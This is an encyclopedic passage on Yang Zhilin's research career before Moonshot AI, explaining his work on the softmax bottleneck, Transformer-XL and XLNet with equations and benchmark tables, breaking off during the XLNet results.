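# Yang Zhilin's research career before Moonshot AI: Transformer-XL, XLNet and Recurrent AI

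## Studies at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, and research before 2019

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), who publishes as Zhilin Yang, is a Chinese computer scientist who founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi language models, in 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) reported that many analysts judged it a match for the leading American models. That release is the main reason his earlier career now draws attention. Before Moonshot, he earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and co-wrote two 2019 language-model papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. He also co-founded his first company, Recurrent AI, while still a student.

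### Education and internships

Yang grew up in Shantou, in the southern province of Guangdong, and entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 to study thermal engineering. He switched to computing in his second year after finding that it interested him more, according to Sina's *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026), a repost of a profile from the business publisher Caixin. In an interview with Tsinghua's computer science alumni association, Yang partly credited the change to a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel. In the first term of his second year, he joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded the AI company Zhipu (now Z.ai). When Tang recommended him for a university scholarship in 2014, he called Yang the best and most gifted student he had met in several years. Yang finished in 2015 with the top grade average among 124 students and the first-place thesis award, according to Siebel Scholars'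 *Zhilin Yang*, the page of a fellowship he later held.

He moved to Carnegie Mellon University the same year. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a deep-learning researcher who also directed AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, a machine-learning specialist who moved to Google during Yang's doctorate. Yang completed the PhD in 2019 with the thesis *Advances in Generative Feature Learning*. He took four years, about two fewer than the American norm, according to The Wire China (2025). Salakhutdinov told the same outlet that Yang was unusual in being both a strong scientist and a strong programmer.

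MoneyWeek's profile *Yang Zhilin* mistakenly gives 2015, the year Yang began his doctorate, as the year he completed it. Siebel Scholars lists him in Carnegie Mellon's class of 2019, and NVIDIA described him as a third-year student when it gave him a PhD fellowship.

Yang was a student intern at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta) and at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group. The dated news list on his website places him at Facebook from May to August 2017, with Jason Weston as mentor, and at Google from May 2018, with Quoc V. Le as mentor. It gives no end date for the Google internship. Sources sometimes describe these internships as regular jobs. Innovators Under 35's *Zhilin Yang* says he "worked for" both groups, and The Wire China places both jobs after his doctorate.

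Yang's affiliations on his papers fit this account. A paper he released in May 2018 with three Facebook researchers lists him only under Carnegie Mellon. Transformer-XL, from January 2019, lists him under both Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain. XLNet, from June 2019, lists him only under Carnegie Mellon, although Le is a co-author. These affiliations can't show when an internship ended, but none of them suggests a staff post.

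The fellowship pages also carry the publication counts that later profiles repeat. NVIDIA credited him with 11 papers in two years, nine of them as first author; Siebel Scholars has 12 and nine. The two biographies share so much wording that Yang probably supplied both. His news list bears out the lower total, since it records exactly 11 acceptances at major conferences between April 2016 and January 2018. Siebel Scholars adds that NVIDIA awarded only 11 such fellowships worldwide that year. As for influence, an AI-generated summary of a profile by Caixin Global puts his whole career at more than 20 papers and 52,000 citations. More than 20,000 belong to the two 2019 papers with Le, by the count in NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*

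### Language models, attention and pretraining

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The usual kind reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

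Researchers compare such models by perplexity, which they compute on text that the model did not see in training:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model that gave 50 words an equal chance at every step, with the right word always among them, would score 50. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

When Yang began his doctorate, the standard language model was a recurrent network. It processes tokens in order and updates a hidden state, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, with each new token. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose internal gates control how much of the old state is kept at each update. Recurrent networks have trouble using information from much earlier in a text. Information about a name on the first page has to pass through every later update before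 it can affect a prediction on the third, and much of it is lost. The steps also have to run one after another, which makes training slow.

Attention lets a network use a noun when processing a pronoun 80 words later, without passing the information through the words in between. For each position in the text, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the other positions, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The position then receives the weighted average of the values.

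The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, builds a whole network out of attention layers, without recurrence. It can process all positions of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. But attention alone ignores word order, so the designer has to add information about position. Transformer-XL addressed another limit of the original design, which processes text in fixed-length segments and carries nothing from one to the next.

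XLNet is a method for pretraining, in which engineers train a network on a large body of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict missing or following tokens. They then fine-tune the network by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Pretraining needs no human annotators because the text itself contains the answers, and fine-tuning can start from a network that already encodes a good deal about language.

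### Learning from unlabelled data

According to his biography on NVIDIA's fellowship page, Yang aimed to teach machines language "without a large, static labeled dataset". He tried several approaches in his papers, only some of which involved text.

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) used citations to help classify scientific papers by subject when only 20 papers per subject were labelled. Its method, Planetoid, learns a vector for each paper by training it to predict both the paper's subject, where a label exists, and which other papers are nearby in the citation graph. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, one variant of Planetoid classified 75.7% correctly, against 68.0% for the best competing method. But on the Citeseer collection, an older technique beat the same variant by about a percentage point.

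A year later, Yang worked on image classification with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces fake images and a discriminator that tries to detect them. If the discriminator must also sort real images into classes, it can learn from unlabelled images as well. Researchers had noticed that the generators that made the best images did not produce the best classifiers. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and Yang, 2017) showed mathematically why this happens under the discriminator's usual training objective. Fakes that perfectly match the real data don't help the discriminator find the boundaries between classes, but fakes that fall in the empty regions between classes help it draw boundaries there. A later survey, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), calls a generator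 of such fakes a "complement generator" because it covers the space that real data leaves empty.

*GLoMo* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) came closest to the pretraining that soon took over the field. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was a co-author. GLoMo transfers relations between words to new tasks, whereas the usual practice was to transfer pretrained vectors that represent the words themselves. One network reads a sentence and outputs a table of weights, much like attention, for how strongly each word depends on every other word. A second network uses that table to predict the surrounding text. After training both networks on 700 million tokens of Wikipedia, the researchers discarded the second and fed the first one's tables into models for other tasks.

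GLoMo's gains were modest. On SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, the F1 score (which measures word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 78.73 to 79.90. When the researchers replaced the learned tables with random ones, the score fell back to 78.82, so the improvement came from what the network had learned about word relations. GLoMo deliberately separated attention from word vectors, whereas the models that came to dominate, including XLNet, transfer the entire pretrained network.

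HotpotQA, from September 2018, is the exception in this series because it supplies labelled data. It is a collection of questions that require "multi-hop" reasoning, which means combining facts from more than one text, and it marks the sentences that support each answer. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Zhilin Yang*, lists Yoshua Bengio, another of the 2018 Turing laureates, among the paper's co-authors. When profiles mention that Yang published with LeCun and Bengio, they are referring to GLoMo and HotpotQA.

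### The softmax bottleneck

In November 2017, Yang, Zihang Dai, Salakhutdinov and Cohen released *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, a paper about language models proper. Siebel Scholars singled it out as Yang's most notable paper at the time, and the ICLR conference chose it for an oral presentation, which only 2% of submissions received. Dai was also the first author of the GAN paper, and he and Yang later wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet together.

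The argument concerns the last step of a language model. By then the network has compressed everything it has read, the context *c*, into a hidden vector $h_c$ with *d* dimensions. Each word *x* in the vocabulary also has a vector $w_x$ of the same size. The model multiplies the two vectors to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x\mid c)=\frac{\exp(h_c\cdot w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_c\cdot w_{x'})}$$

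Taking logarithms removes the exponential and leaves $\log P(x\mid c)=h_c\cdot w_x-\log Z_c$, where $Z_c$ is the sum in the denominator, which is the same for every word. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a huge table with one row for each possible context and one column for each word. The model's version of this table is the product of two thin matrices, one of context vectors and one of word vectors, minus a constant for each row.

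The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has, so in a table of rank 5, every row is a weighted sum of the same five rows. A product of matrices whose shared side has length *d* has rank at most *d*, and adding the row constants can raise the rank by one. The network's table therefore has rank at most *d* + 1, however well the rest of the network works.

The constraint is easiest to see when *d* = 1, so that each context and each word has a single number. The log-odds between two words (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) then equal the context's number times the difference between the words' numbers. Suppose that in one context the log-odds of "tea" over "coffee" are 1, and those of "coffee" over "soup" are 2. The second figure must then be twice the first in every other context, whatever the text is about. More dimensions loosen the constraint but do not remove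 it. With *d* = 400, about 400 contexts can have their own log-odds, and the log-odds in every other context must be weighted sums of those.

Let *A* be the table of true log-probabilities for real language. *Sigsoftmax* (2018), a follow-up by other researchers, restates the theorem: if *d* is smaller than the rank of *A* minus one, the model gives wrong probabilities for at least one context, whatever its parameters. Nobody can measure the rank of *A*, because nobody has the true probabilities, but a high rank is plausible. Contexts vary without limit, and each shifts the odds among tens of thousands of words in its own way, so it would be surprising if a few hundred basic patterns generated all these shifts. The error the theorem guarantees could be too small to matter, so the original paper's case rests on its experiments.

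One remedy is to enlarge *d*. That multiplies the parameters, since every word's vector grows too, and Smerity, in *Understanding the Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS)*, observed that word vectors of more than about 400 dimensions had not helped in practice. (Smerity is the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, co-creator of the model that Yang's group set out to beat.) The paper's own solution keeps *d* small and computes several softmaxes:

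$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{c,k}\,\frac{\exp(h_{c,k}\cdot w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_{c,k}\cdot w_{x'})},\qquad \sum_{k}\pi_{c,k}=1$$

The model derives *K* different vectors from the one hidden vector, runs a softmax on each, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights $\pi_{c,k}$ that also depend on the context. All *K* share the same word vectors, so the mixture adds few parameters. It lifts the limit because the averaging happens after the softmax. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials does not simplify into a product of two vectors, so the table of log-probabilities no longer splits into two thin matrices. Averaging the hidden vectors first and then applying one softmax would not lift the limit, because the average is another vector of *d* dimensions.

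Smerity checked this on untrained networks with random weights, 32 dimensions and 1,000 words. The ordinary softmax gave an estimated rank of 34, and Smerity attributed the excess over the theoretical maximum of 33 to numerical tolerance. A mixture of two softmaxes gave 629, and a mixture of five gave 997.

Yang and his co-authors started from AWD-LSTM, a carefully regularised LSTM by Merity and colleagues that held the best results on two small benchmarks. On one of these, Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, test perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.44 when they used 15 softmaxes instead of one and slightly fewer parameters (22 million against 24 million). Both perplexities were measured after fine-tuning, which in this literature means a second round of optimisation on the same text rather than training for a new task.

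| Test text and setting | One softmax | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, after fine-tuning | 57.3 | 54.44 |
| Penn Treebank, with dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 47.69 |
| WikiText-2, after fine-tuning | 65.8 | 61.45 |
| WikiText-2, with dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 40.68 |
| One Billion Word | 42.77 | 37.10 |

Dynamic evaluation helps any model, because it lets the model keep adjusting its parameters as it processes the test text. The larger gap in the One Billion Word comparison was measured against a plain two-layer LSTM, not the best system of the day. The comparison is still informative, because overfitting is unlikely on a corpus of that size and the mixture lowered perplexity by about as much on the training text as on the test text. The benefit therefore came from a better fit, as the theory predicts, rather than from accidental regularisation.

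The group also ran ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component to see what it contributes. A version that averaged the hidden vectors before a single softmax, with the same number of parameters, scored 57.55 on Penn Treebank without fine-tuning, compared with 55.97 for the true mixture and 58.95 for the plain model. On WikiText-2 the averaged version did worse than the plain model. Evidently an extra layer did not explain the mixture's improvement. On Penn Treebank, the measured rank was 400 for the ordinary softmax, equal to its number of dimensions, and 9,981 out of a possible 10,000 for the mixture.

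It is less certain that higher rank caused the improvement than "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" suggests. In its experiments, rank and accuracy rose together as the number of softmaxes increased. But with three softmaxes, the rank was 6,467, about 16 times that of the plain model, while perplexity was 58.62, barely better than 58.95. Between 10 and 15 softmaxes, the rank grew by only eight while perplexity fell from 56.33 to 55.97. The comparison with the plain model is rough because the three-softmax model used smaller vectors and settings that suited the larger mixture. Still, something besides rank seems to contribute. Smerity suggested one possibility by comparing the mixture to an ensemble, a set of models whose averaged predictions usually beat those of any one member.

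The best evidence against averaging as the full explanation is that the mixture brought no improvement to a model that predicts single characters. Such a model's vocabulary is smaller than the dimension of its hidden vectors, so it has no bottleneck to remove. If averaging alone explained the gains on words, it should have produced some gains on characters too.

In most settings, training with up to 15 softmaxes took two to three times as long as training with one. Most large Transformers since then have kept a single softmax and used hidden vectors with thousands of dimensions. This raises the limit by brute force, which Yang and his co-authors had hoped to avoid.

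## Transformer-XL: reading beyond a fixed length of text

After their work on the softmax bottleneck, which limits how a language model turns context into probabilities, Yang and Zihang Dai's next joint project addressed how much context the model has. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) presented a Transformer that carries information from one segment of text to the next. "XL" stands for "extra long".

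### Fixed segments and context fragmentation

A Transformer language model compares each token with all the earlier tokens in its input, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. In 2018 researchers therefore cut their training text into short pieces. Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues at Google built the strongest character-level model of the time by training a Transformer on separate segments of a few hundred characters, with no information passing from one segment to the next.

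Such a model can't learn any relation that spans more than one segment. The cuts also fall at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence, so the model has to predict the first few tokens of every segment with almost no context. Dai and colleagues called this context fragmentation. Suppose segments are four words long and a cut divides "The bank raised its" from "rates again on Tuesday". In the second segment the model must predict "again" from "rates" alone, although the useful words are just before the cut. On average, a prediction in a segment of *L* tokens has only (*L* + 1)/2 tokens of context, or about 64 in a segment of 128.

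When testing a model, researchers could avoid the problem with a sliding window. They ran the model on a full segment, kept only the prediction at the last position, then moved the window one token to the right and ran the model again from scratch. This gave every prediction a full window of context, but each one required processing a whole segment.

### Carrying hidden states forward

Transformer-XL stores the hidden states that it computed for one segment and uses them again while it processes the next. Let $h_\tau^{n}$ be the hidden states of segment $\tau$ at layer *n*, with one row for each token. To compute layer *n* for the following segment, the model first joins the stored states to the new ones:

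$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}=\big[\,\mathrm{SG}(h_\tau^{\,n-1})\circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\,\big]$$

The circle means that the two sequences are placed end to end. The model then computes queries from the new segment only, but keys and values from the joined sequence:

$$q=h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_q^\top,\qquad k=\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_k^\top,\qquad v=\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}W_v^\top$$

New tokens can therefore draw on old ones without changing the old states. SG stands for "stop-gradient". During training, an algorithm traces each prediction error back through the network to determine how to adjust the parameters. Here it stops at the segment boundary and treats the stored states as constants, which reduces the computation needed for training. However, this also means that training never directly adjusts the network to store what a later segment will need.

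The reach of this mechanism is longer than two segments, because the stored states themselves contain information from further back. Take a model with three layers, segments of four tokens and a cache that holds one segment, and consider token 16, the last in the fourth segment:

- At layer 3, token 16 draws on the layer-2 states of tokens 9 to 16.
- The layer-2 state of token 9 came from the layer-1 states of tokens 5 to 9.
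- The layer-1 state of token 5 came from the word vectors of tokens 1 to 5.

So information from token 1 can affect the prediction of token 17. A plain Transformer with the same segments could use only tokens 13 to 16. Each layer extends the reach by one segment, so the maximum reach grows with the number of layers times the segment length. One of the group's models had 16 layers and a memory of 640 tokens, which gives a theoretical reach of more than 10,000 tokens.

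The cache can also hold more than one segment. The group set it to one segment's length in training and made it several times longer in testing.

### Relative positions

Caching fails with the original Transformer's way of marking word order, which adds a position vector to each word vector at the input. In *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog, Yang and Le (2019) gave the example of a segment with positions 0, 1, 2, 3. When the model joins it to the next segment, the positions become 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so each token in the old segment has the same position as its counterpart in the new one. The model can't renumber the old tokens because their stored states already contain the old numbers. If it kept counting through the whole text, it would soon reach numbers that did not occur in training.

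The group's solution was to encode only the distance between two tokens, and to do so inside the attention score. In the original Transformer's first layer, the score between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* comes from the word vectors $E$ and the position vectors $U$:

$$A^{\text{abs}}_{i,j}=(E_{x_i}+U_i)^\top W_q^\top W_k\,(E_{x_j}+U_j)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Transformer-XL keeps all four but removes every absolute position:

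$$A^{\text{rel}}_{i,j}=\underbrace{E_{x_i}^\top W_q^\top W_{k,E}E_{x_j}}_{(a)}+\underbrace{E_{x_i}^\top W_q^\top W_{k,R}R_{i-j}}_{(b)}+\underbrace{u^\top W_{k,E}E_{x_j}}_{(c)}+\underbrace{v^\top W_{k,R}R_{i-j}}_{(d)}$$

The vector $R_{i-j}$ stands for the distance between the tokens. The learned vectors *u* and *v* replace the query's own position and are the same for all queries. The key matrix splits into $W_{k,E}$ for content and $W_{k,R}$ for distance. In higher layers, hidden states replace the word vectors.

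- Term (a) measures how well the content of the two tokens matches.
- Term (b) lets the querying token favour certain distances. A verb could give extra weight to the word just before it, for instance.
- Term (c) gives some words more weight than others, whatever the query.
- Term (d) gives some distances more weight than others, whatever the words.

Peter Shaw and colleagues had already used relative distances for machine translation in 2018, but with only the equivalents of terms (a) and (b), and they learned a separate vector for each distance. Transformer-XL computes its distance vectors from fixed sine waves and learns only the matrix that transforms them. It therefore has usable vectors for distances that never came up in training, which allows its memory to be longer in testing than in training.

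Many pairs of positions are the same distance apart, so the model can compute $W_{k,R}R$ once for each distance and shift the results into place, instead of computing a new product for every pair.

Dai and colleagues also examined how a trained model used these terms. Averaged over a validation set (text held back from training), term (a) spread attention almost evenly, apart from a few very close words. Most of the model's general preference for recent text came from term (b), while term (d) added a milder preference for nearby words. A few of the model's 160 attention heads (parallel attention units, each with its own weights) attended to the whole memory.

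### Results

The group tested Transformer-XL on five standard collections of text and set a record on each, although the Penn Treebank result was a record only among systems that did not use a second round of optimisation. Lower scores are better, and parameter counts are in brackets.

| Test text | Measure | Previous best | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 20.5 (247M) | 18.3 (257M) |
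| enwik8 | Bits per character | 1.06 (235M) | 0.99 (277M) |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.13 (235M) | 1.08 (277M) |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 23.7 (1.0B) | 21.8 (0.8B) |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 55.3 (24M) | 54.52 (24M) |

Transformer-XL was the first model to score below one bit per character on a widely used character-level test. One bit per character corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or the uncertainty of a coin toss at every character.

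WikiText-103 suits Transformer-XL best because it consists of 28,000 whole Wikipedia articles that average 3,600 tokens. The previous best result on it also came from a Transformer, which Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had released only months earlier. Transformer-XL's lead was much wider over the best recurrent network of the same size (151 million parameters), with a perplexity of 24.0 against 33.0.

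Comparisons that account for model size are fairer than records, and the results are mixed. On enwik8, a 12-layer Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters matched Al-Rfou's 64-layer model, which had 235 million. On One Billion Word, Transformer-XL beat Baevski and Auli's model by only 0.6 (23.5 against 24.1) when both had 460 million parameters. On Penn Treebank, the mixture of softmaxes that Yang and Dai had added to an LSTM in 2017 still scored slightly better, at 54.44, when given a second round of optimisation.

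### What each part contributed

In ablations on WikiText-103, the group used a smaller model with 128 million parameters and training segments of 128 tokens.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full Transformer-XL | 26.77 |
| With Shaw's relative encoding | 27.94 |
| Without recurrence, but with segments of 176 tokens | 27.98 |
| Trained on predictions in the later half of each segment only | 28.33 |
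| Without recurrence | 29.02 |
| Plain Transformer | 31.16 |

Recurrence made the largest single difference, 2.25 points. Some of that advantage came from using more memory on the chip, since the cache takes up space. When the group lengthened the segments in the version without recurrence so that it used the same amount of memory, recurrence still did better, but by only 1.21 points.

The plain Transformer in the table also differs from Transformer-XL in that it learned only from predictions in the second half of each segment. This restriction excludes predictions made with very little context, and the group found that absolute positions worked well only under it. The table also has no model that combines recurrence with absolute positions. The argument that the two are incompatible is convincing, but the group did not publish a measurement of how much combining them hurts performance.

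Extending attention to 500 tokens during testing lowered perplexity from 27.02 to 26.77 with the new encoding. The version with Shaw's encoding did not improve with a longer span.

A separate experiment measured the effect of context fragmentation on One Billion Word, a dataset of shuffled sentences. Because adjacent sentences are unrelated, only the earlier words of the same sentence help with prediction. Any improvement from recurrence therefore can't come from long-range relations, and likely comes from recovering the beginnings of sentences that segment boundaries had cut off. Recurrence lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, so fragmentation was a substantial problem even in text where nothing beyond the sentence matters.

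### The headline figures

According to the paper's abstract, Transformer-XL learns dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks do and 450% longer than standard Transformers do, and it runs up to 1,800 times faster in evaluation. All three figures depend on the choice of baseline.

The two percentages use a measure that the group devised, called relative effective context length. It estimates how much context a model can have before more stops helping. For a group of models under comparison, let $f_i(c,c')$ be an average over positions in the test text. At each position it takes the smaller of two losses: the lowest that any model in the group achieves with *c* words of context, and the loss of model *i* with a longer context of *c′* words. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right word.) The gain from the longer context is then

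$$g_i(c,c')=\frac{e^{f_i(c,c)}-e^{f_i(c,c')}}{e^{f_i(c,c)}}$$

The procedure lengthens the context until the gain falls below 1%, and the length at that point is the score. Because all the models have to improve on the same baseline, a weak model can't score well just by having more room for improvement. The group calculated the scores over all positions and over the hardest ones, where a short context did worst.

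| Model | All positions | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 151M | 700 | 900 |
| QRNN | 300 | 500 |
| LSTM | 200 | 400 |
| Transformer-XL, 128M | 500 | 700 |
| The same without recurrence | 300 | 300 |
| Plain Transformer | 128 | 128 |

The "80%" compares 900 words for Transformer-XL with 500 for the QRNN, a fast type of recurrent network. The "450%" compares 700 words for Transformer-XL with 128 for the plain Transformer. Both comparisons use only the hardest tenth of positions. Over all positions, Transformer-XL's advantage would be larger over the QRNN, at 133%, and smaller over the plain Transformer, at 291%.

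The plain Transformer's score of 128 matches the length of its training segments, which the experimenters chose, so a plain model with longer segments could have scored higher. The comparison with recurrent networks is more informative because they have no such cut-off. Transformer-XL's 900 words is still less than a tenth of the theoretical reach of a 16-layer model with a 640-token memory.

The speed figure comes from a comparison with the sliding window, in which the plain model recomputes everything for each new token. *MicroNet for Efficient Language Modeling* (2020) attributes this cost to absolute positions: when the window moves by one token, every token in it gets a new position, and the earlier results are no longer valid. Transformer-XL only has to process the new token. Its advantage therefore depends on the length of the window:

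| Attention length | Plain Transformer slower by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 3,800 | 1,874 |
| 2,800 | 1,409 |
| 1,800 | 773 |
| 800 | 363 |

In every row, the speedup factor is about half the attention length or slightly less. A less demanding test, in which the window moved by half its length each time, would have made the factor far smaller. The plain model would then process each token only about twice, and every prediction would still have at least half a window of context. The figures don't cover training, where the plain model handles all positions of a segment at once.

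The abstract also mentions coherent articles of "thousands of tokens". In the appendix, the group describes giving the model up to 512 tokens of a real article, then generating 500 or 1,000 tokens at a time. The group printed the first three results without selecting among them, and acknowledged that the text was sometimes relevant but not to the point.

### Shared credit and an earlier version

According to a footnote in the Transformer-XL paper, Yang and Dai contributed equally, and Dai's name came first because they reversed the order used on the softmax paper. They switched back for XLNet, with Yang first. The other co-authors of Transformer-XL were Le, Salakhutdinov, and Yiming Yang and Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon.

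The group first submitted the paper to the ICLR conference as *Transformer-XL: Language Modeling with Longer-Term Dependency*, but ICLR did not accept it. They posted an updated version online on 9 January 2019, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper in March. By June, they had revised the online version twice.

### What became of the two techniques

XLNet adopted both techniques within months. Other researchers kept developing segment recurrence for several years. *LaMemo* (2022) kept the stored states but updated them with information from later tokens, and *Memory-efficient Stochastic methods for Memory-based Transformers* (2023) still built on Transformer-XL.

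Most leading language models use a more direct solution to the problem, a much longer segment. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) notes that Transformer-XL connects blocks of text without reducing the number of comparisons attention makes within each block. Faster attention software and chips with more memory later made it practical to train on tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so a link between segments became less necessary. These models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text, which avoids the same kind of recomputation as Transformer-XL's cache, but caching within a single window is older than Transformer-XL.

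Some recent models again carry a state from one stretch of text to the next, but in a different form. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from late 2025, use a recurrent form of attention in three of every four layers. Each of these layers compresses all the earlier text into a state of fixed size, whereas Transformer-XL keeps a separate vector for each token in its memory. Training can also trace errors back through the fixed-size state, but Transformer-XL's stop-gradient prevents this for its stored vectors.

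The four-term score has largely given way to rotary position embedding, which Su Jianlin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $G_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, then

$$(G_i q)^\top(G_j k)=q^\top G_{j-i}\,k$$

so the score depends on the positions only through the distance between them. This keeps Transformer-XL's principle without its extra terms, and the score remains a single product of two vectors, which fast attention software handles well. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all adopted it. Kimi Linear has no positional encoding at all in its full-attention layers, because its recurrent layers already supply the order of the words.

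## XLNet: pretraining on many prediction orders

Transformer-XL predicts text from left to right. That suits generating text, but in early 2019 most researchers wanted pretrained networks for tasks such as answering questions about a passage, where the words after a given word can matter as much as those before it. Google's BERT had beaten left-to-right models on such tasks in late 2018 by using the text on both sides of a word. In June 2019, five months after Transformer-XL, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) proposed XLNet, a way to train on both sides while still predicting tokens one after another.

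### What BERT's objective leaves out

BERT's pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a special mask symbol, and trains the network to recover the selected tokens from the rest. Yang and his co-authors objected that the mask symbol never appears in the text the network processes after pretraining, and that BERT predicts each selected token separately, as if it were independent of the others.

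Their example was the sentence "New York is a city", with "New" and "York" as the words to predict. If *c* stands for the three visible words, BERT maximises

$$\log p(\text{New}\mid c)+\log p(\text{York}\mid c)$$

A model that predicts "New" first can use it to predict "York":

$$\log p(\text{New}\mid c)+\log p(\text{York}\mid c,\text{New})$$

Suppose that half of the names before "is a city" are "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles". At best, BERT gives "New" and "Los" a probability of ½ each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" ½ each in the second. Multiplying these gives "New York" and "New Angeles" ¼ each. Predicting the words in sequence gives "New York" ½ × 1 = ½, which is correct, and "New Angeles" zero.

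This omission affects only tokens that BERT hides at the same time. BERT hides 15% of tokens at random, so "New" remains visible in about 85% of the cases where "York" is hidden, and BERT can learn the connection from those cases. The argument therefore shows only that XLNet can learn more from the same set of targets.

### Permutation language modelling

The product of predictions that gives a text's probability can follow any order. A text of *T* tokens has *T*! possible orders. XLNet samples one order *z* at a time and trains the network to maximise

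$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\ldots,x_{z_{t-1}})\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the position that comes *t*-th in the sampled order. The network is trained to give each token a high probability given the tokens before it in that order, on average over all orders. Every token keeps its original position in the text, and the order only changes which other tokens each token can use.

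With four tokens and the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the model predicts:

- token 3 from no other token in the text
- token 2 from token 3
- token 4 from tokens 3 and 2
- token 1 from tokens 3, 2 and 4

If the next sampled order is 1, 4, 2, 3, the model predicts token 3 from all the others. The model uses the same parameters for every order, so it learns to use context from both sides of each position. XLNet took the idea of averaging over orders from NADE, an earlier method for estimating probabilities, and adapted it to pretrain a Transformer.

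### Two streams of hidden states

An ordinary Transformer can't learn this objective. A left-to-right model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the latest token, which works because the target is always one place to the right. With random orders, the target could be at any position the model hasn't processed yet. After processing "is a city", the model might have to predict position 1 ("New") or position 2 ("York"), but its hidden state would be the same in both cases, and so would its prediction.

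The model therefore needs a hidden state that depends on the target's position. When the model predicts the token at position 2, the state there must not contain that token, or the task becomes trivial, but the same state must contain it to help predict tokens that come later in the prediction order.

XLNet resolves this by computing two hidden states for each position. The content state *h* includes the token, like a normal Transformer state. The query state *g* includes the position and the permitted context, but not the token. At each layer *m*, both use attention with the same parameters:

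$$g_{z_t}^{(m)}\leftarrow\text{Attention}\big(Q=g_{z_t}^{(m-1)},\;KV=h_{z_{<t}}^{(m-1)}\big)$$

$$h_{z_t}^{(m)}\leftarrow\text{Attention}\big(Q=h_{z_t}^{(m-1)},\;KV=h_{z_{\le t}}^{(m-1)}\big)$$

The query and content streams differ only in which tokens supply their keys and values. A query state uses the tokens earlier in the prediction order, while a content state also uses the token at its own position. In the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the query state at position 4 uses the content of tokens 3 and 2, and the content state uses tokens 3, 2 and 4. All query states start from the same learned vector, so the model distinguishes between positions through the relative distances it takes from Transformer-XL. It makes its predictions from the final query states. Fine-tuning drops the query stream and uses the content stream as a normal Transformer-XL.

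### Partial prediction and cached memory

In early experiments, training on whole permutations converged slowly. The first tokens in any order are very hard to predict because they have almost no context. Yang and his co-authors therefore trained XLNet to predict only the last tokens in each order, about one in six for the large model. The project's release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *XLNet*, list 85 predictions for every 512 tokens, or about 17%. This is close to BERT's 15%, so the two methods are more alike in practice than their formulas suggest. The targets were runs of one to five neighbouring tokens, for which the dependencies that BERT omits matter most.

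Like Transformer-XL, XLNet stores the content states of the previous segment. The stored states work with any new prediction order because their positional encodings depend only on the tokens' positions in the text.

### The June 2019 results

The group trained XLNet-Large, which is about the size of BERT-Large, on 32.89 billion subword tokens. Wikipedia and a collection of books, the sources used for BERT, supplied 3.87 billion. Most of the rest came from web pages. Training took about 2.5 days on 512 of Google's TPU v3 chips and ran for 500,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each.

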